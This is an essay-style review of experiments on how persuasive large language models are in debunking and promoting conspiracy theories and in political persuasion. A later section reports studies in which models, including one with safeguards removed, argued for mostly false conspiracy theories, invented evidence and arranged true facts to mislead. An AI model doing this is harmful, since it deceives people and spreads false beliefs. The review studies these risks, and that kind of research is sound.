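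*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) compared debunking dialogues with a written fact sheet. Its two experiments each took place about a week after a shooting: the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The participants were 472 and 1,042 Americans, respectively, who suspected a conspiracy. About half had a debunking dialogue with a language model. The rest either read a fact sheet listing 15 pieces of information or debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions.

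The dialogue lowered belief by 5.6 points more than the fact sheet in the Trump experiment and by 6.5 points more in the Kirk experiment. The GMO chatbot showed no advantage over a list, perhaps because Altay's list paired each common objection with a rebuttal, while the fact sheet was a general account of the event. The Kirk sheet covered where the shot came from, how police found the suspect and what he had engraved on his ammunition, but it did not address the theory, popular at the time, that Israel was responsible.

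The fact sheet was also a weak comparison. Its readers were only about one point less convinced than the people who had talked about pets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Kirk sheet was also short, with about 450 words that take around two minutes to read, while the dialogues lasted 6.9 minutes on average.

In the Kirk experiment, the two groups had access to similar facts. The model's instructions repeated the fact sheet almost word for word, and the researchers allowed it to search the web only to verify facts. Its advantage probably came less from having more information about the shooting than from applying that information to each person's suspicions. In the Trump experiment, the instructions, unlike the fact sheet, also covered claims that investigators had already refuted, such as that the shooting was staged.

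Dropouts are another reason the Trump result is less secure. Across all participants, 32 people quit during the debunking dialogue and nobody quit while reading the fact sheet. Costello and colleagues reasonably counted them as unchanged, but under their most pessimistic assumptions the dialogue's advantage over the fact sheet could disappear. The Kirk result held up under the same assumptions.

Neither experiment tested the effect of choice, because participants didn't pick from a menu. The experiments give some support to the idea that dialogue persuades better because its replies adapt to the person, although the dialogue also had more text, took more time and contained more relevant content. A stricter test would compare the dialogue with a sheet that rebutted the main theories in circulation and took seven minutes to read. If the dialogue still had a six-point advantage, the adaptive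 replies would be the likely reason.

### Two hundred words against nine minutes

The largest comparison of conversation and text concerns political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults and had LLMs argue for a position on one of 707 issues. Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by a model. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o (a difference of 2.9 points on a 100-point scale) and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5 (3.6 points). The message alone therefore moved opinion by about seven points, roughly two-thirds as much as the conversation did.

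The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so they may have persuaded more because they contained more information. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable factual claims in each one and found that models were more persuasive under the instructions that led them to make more claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, a conversation would need 10 to 12 more claims than the message to explain the gap. The average conversation in the project had only 5.6, but a newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 when the researchers told it to rely on facts. Information could explain the whole gap for some conversations and only part of it for others. This calculation is rough because the rate comes from comparing different instructions and may not apply to comparing a conversation with a written message.

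A later experiment reduced the amount of information a model gave while still letting it converse. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) normally let their models write nearly 300 words per reply with almost no delay. In one condition, they limited a model to the pace of the champion debaters it was competing against, about 55 words every minute and a half. The model could still respond to anything people said, and conversations still ran to more than six turns. But it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37, and its effect fell by 4.2 points from roughly 14.

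The slower model also seemed more human and was a little less enjoyable to talk to, so the restriction changed more than the amount of information. Still, participants' ratings fell most for argument strength and how much they had learned. This suggests that information accounts for a good part of a conversation's advantage over a short message. That explanation also fits the HPV trial, where the chatbots had no advantage over government materials about three times as long as the 200-word message.

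Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, tried to keep the information the same across formats. They gave people five arguments for recycling or public transport, each with a supporting fact, as an essay, a chatbot conversation or a text-based game. In the chatbot group, 79% said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29% in the essay group. But 29% of both groups said they were more inclined to act. With only 14 people in each of these groups, the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference in intentions. Participants also rated their own change, and someone who enjoyed a conversation may overestimate its effect.

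*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found no significant difference between interactive and one-shot formats (p = 0.525), but it pooled only seven studies, which supplied 12 estimates. More importantly, each estimate compared an LLM with a human persuader. If conversation made people and models more persuasive by the same amount, the gap between them would stay the same, and the meta-analysis would show no effect of format.

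When Hölbling and colleagues also took account of the topic and the model, interactive formats were more persuasive. They estimated six numbers from 12 data points and warn that the analysis may fit chance patterns in the data. Neither result is much evidence about whether a chatbot or a page would serve a reader better.

How long the effects last seems to depend on the subject. One month after the 2025 experiments on political issues, 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained. In the 2026 experiments, the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size, after 5 to 10 months. The 2024 debunking dialogues kept their full effect for two months. This may be because people keep hearing arguments on both sides of political issues, while someone who has given up a belief about the moon landing rarely has a reason to return to it. These follow-ups covered conversations,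 so they do not show whether the effects of written arguments fade sooner.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

Costello, Pennycook and Rand took the debunking dialogue apart in *Just the Facts*. In their first experiment, 1,290 believers in conspiracy theories talked either to the usual model or to a version with one feature changed:

| Version of the dialogue | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
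|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Just-the-Facts | Told the model to inform people, without trying to persuade them | 11.6 |
| Concise | Told the model to be brief, which halved its output | 13.8 |
| Overt | Told participants that the model would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Adversarial | Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| No Facts | Told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

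Two further versions changed how the researchers measured belief, and neither made a detectable difference. Only the No Facts version was clearly weaker than the full dialogue. In that version, the model still told people their theory was false, but used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

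"Facts" is shorthand here for reasoned argument of any kind, all of which the instruction ruled out. In the Trump experiment, where almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the model relied less on evidence than usual and more on urging people to withhold judgment and look for credible sources. Belief still fell by seven points more than in the group that talked about pets. Apparently, pointing out that there is no evidence for a theory can reduce belief in it, even with little evidence against it.

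The other features may still matter a little, since the experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, more than half of the full effect. This may explain why telling people the chatbot's purpose had no detectable disadvantage in the Overt version, while *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which used a chatbot that spoke for a campaign promoting a policy, reports that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion. Belief fell by nearly two points less in the Overt version than in the full dialogue, so both results are compatible with disclosure making a chatbot modestly less persuasive.

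Shortening the replies in the Concise version did not visibly make the model less persuasive, but slowing a model to a debater's pace did. This may be because the concise model lost fewer facts. It went from 26 factual claims per conversation to about 18, while the slowed model went from 37 to 12. A few well-chosen facts may also be enough to undermine a specific claim about the world, whereas an opinion on taxation can rest on many considerations.

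The second experiment, with 903 people, tested whether the back-and-forth added to the effect. Some participants had the full dialogue, and others received a single message in which the model answered the evidence they had described. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the dialogue, 11.8 after the message, and 1.4 in a control group that discussed something unrelated. Costello and colleagues estimate that the message had 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%, so the back-and-forth may add something.

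This separates two parts of a discussion that are relevant to Altay's theory: hearing an answer to one's own objection and being able to object again. The first seems to matter more. The single message was still tailored, because the model wrote it for one reader. Measuring how much that tailoring adds would require another group that received a good standard rebuttal of the same theory. In Hackenburg's 2025 experiments, giving the model people's opinions, reasons or demographic details made it only 0.4 points more persuasive on average, which suggests that such information adds little once a conversation is under way. But a model in a conversation can learn someone's reasons from what they type, so this doesn't show that a generic rebuttal would do as well.

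### Arguing for the conspiracy theory

Altay's claim that people move towards good arguments still needed to be tested with bad ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an LLM then argued for or against it. The researchers checked the theories and judged about nine in ten to be false.

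| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The model was about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them, except when the researchers told it to be accurate. In the first study, people even rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them. A seventh model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory it was told to promote, and belief fell by 14 points.

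Whether this refutes Altay's claim depends on whether a good argument must have true premises. The models often invented evidence, which participants couldn't easily check during the conversation. Someone who reads about a laboratory report that confirms their suspicion is right to take it seriously if the report exists. So participants may well have been responding to arguments that would have been good if the evidence had been real. If a good argument must also have true premises, the claim fails, at least for people who are undecided. The people in these studies had no firm view to start with, unlike the Strasbourg participants faced with the flat-Earth book.

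The truth gained an advantage when the researchers required the model to be accurate. The instruction cut the rise in false belief by about two-thirds and left the debunking roughly as effective as before. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model argued against the theory instead of for it. But even when it argued for the theory as instructed, it was about a third less persuasive than standard GPT-4o. Its remaining effect came largely from true statements that it selected and arranged to mislead, which a fact-checker would have trouble flagging.

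People also gave up the new beliefs easily. In the first study, a second conversation corrected the false claims, and belief dropped to about six points below where it had started. Debunking also produced large changes more often, with 16% of people moving by 40 points or more, compared with 7% after a conversation that promoted the theory.

Companies and campaigns that want persuasive chatbots may unintentionally get inaccurate ones. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate overall. Instructing the newer GPT-4o to rely on information, the most persuasive strategy, reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%, perhaps because a model that makes a great many claims runs out of true ones. The false claims themselves do not seem to have helped. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but became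 no more persuasive.

Participants in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also didn't notice false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with whether people felt that their partner had lied (0.05). People may become warier with experience. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that people followed a deceptive LLM's advice less often as a series of questions went on, but kept following a truthful LLM's advice.

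Before most of these experiments were run, Altay and Mercier argued with Felix Simon, in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They gave three main reasons: more misinformation would have little effect because demand for it is limited, better-made misinformation would add little because its producers can already make it convincing, and personalised messages have small effects.

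"Misinformation reloaded?", which Altay wrote with Felix Simon and Hugo Mercier, argued that generative AI would do little to make misinformation more influential by improving its quality or personalising it. The evidence supports the argument about personalisation, which added less than half a point to persuasion in Hackenburg's 2025 experiments. The argument about quality looks weaker now, because a chatbot that can invent an answer to any doubt raised belief in conspiracy theories by 12 to 23 points in a few minutes. However, no group in those studies read ordinary conspiracy material, so they don't show whether the chatbot was more persuasive.

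The experiments barely test the argument about demand, because researchers recruited people and paid them to talk. The last of the four conspiracy studies does offer evidence on how far false beliefs might spread. Participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said whether they would share it. The proportion willing to share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after debunking. It rose by at most nine points after a model had argued for the theory, and the rise was not statistically significant for any model.
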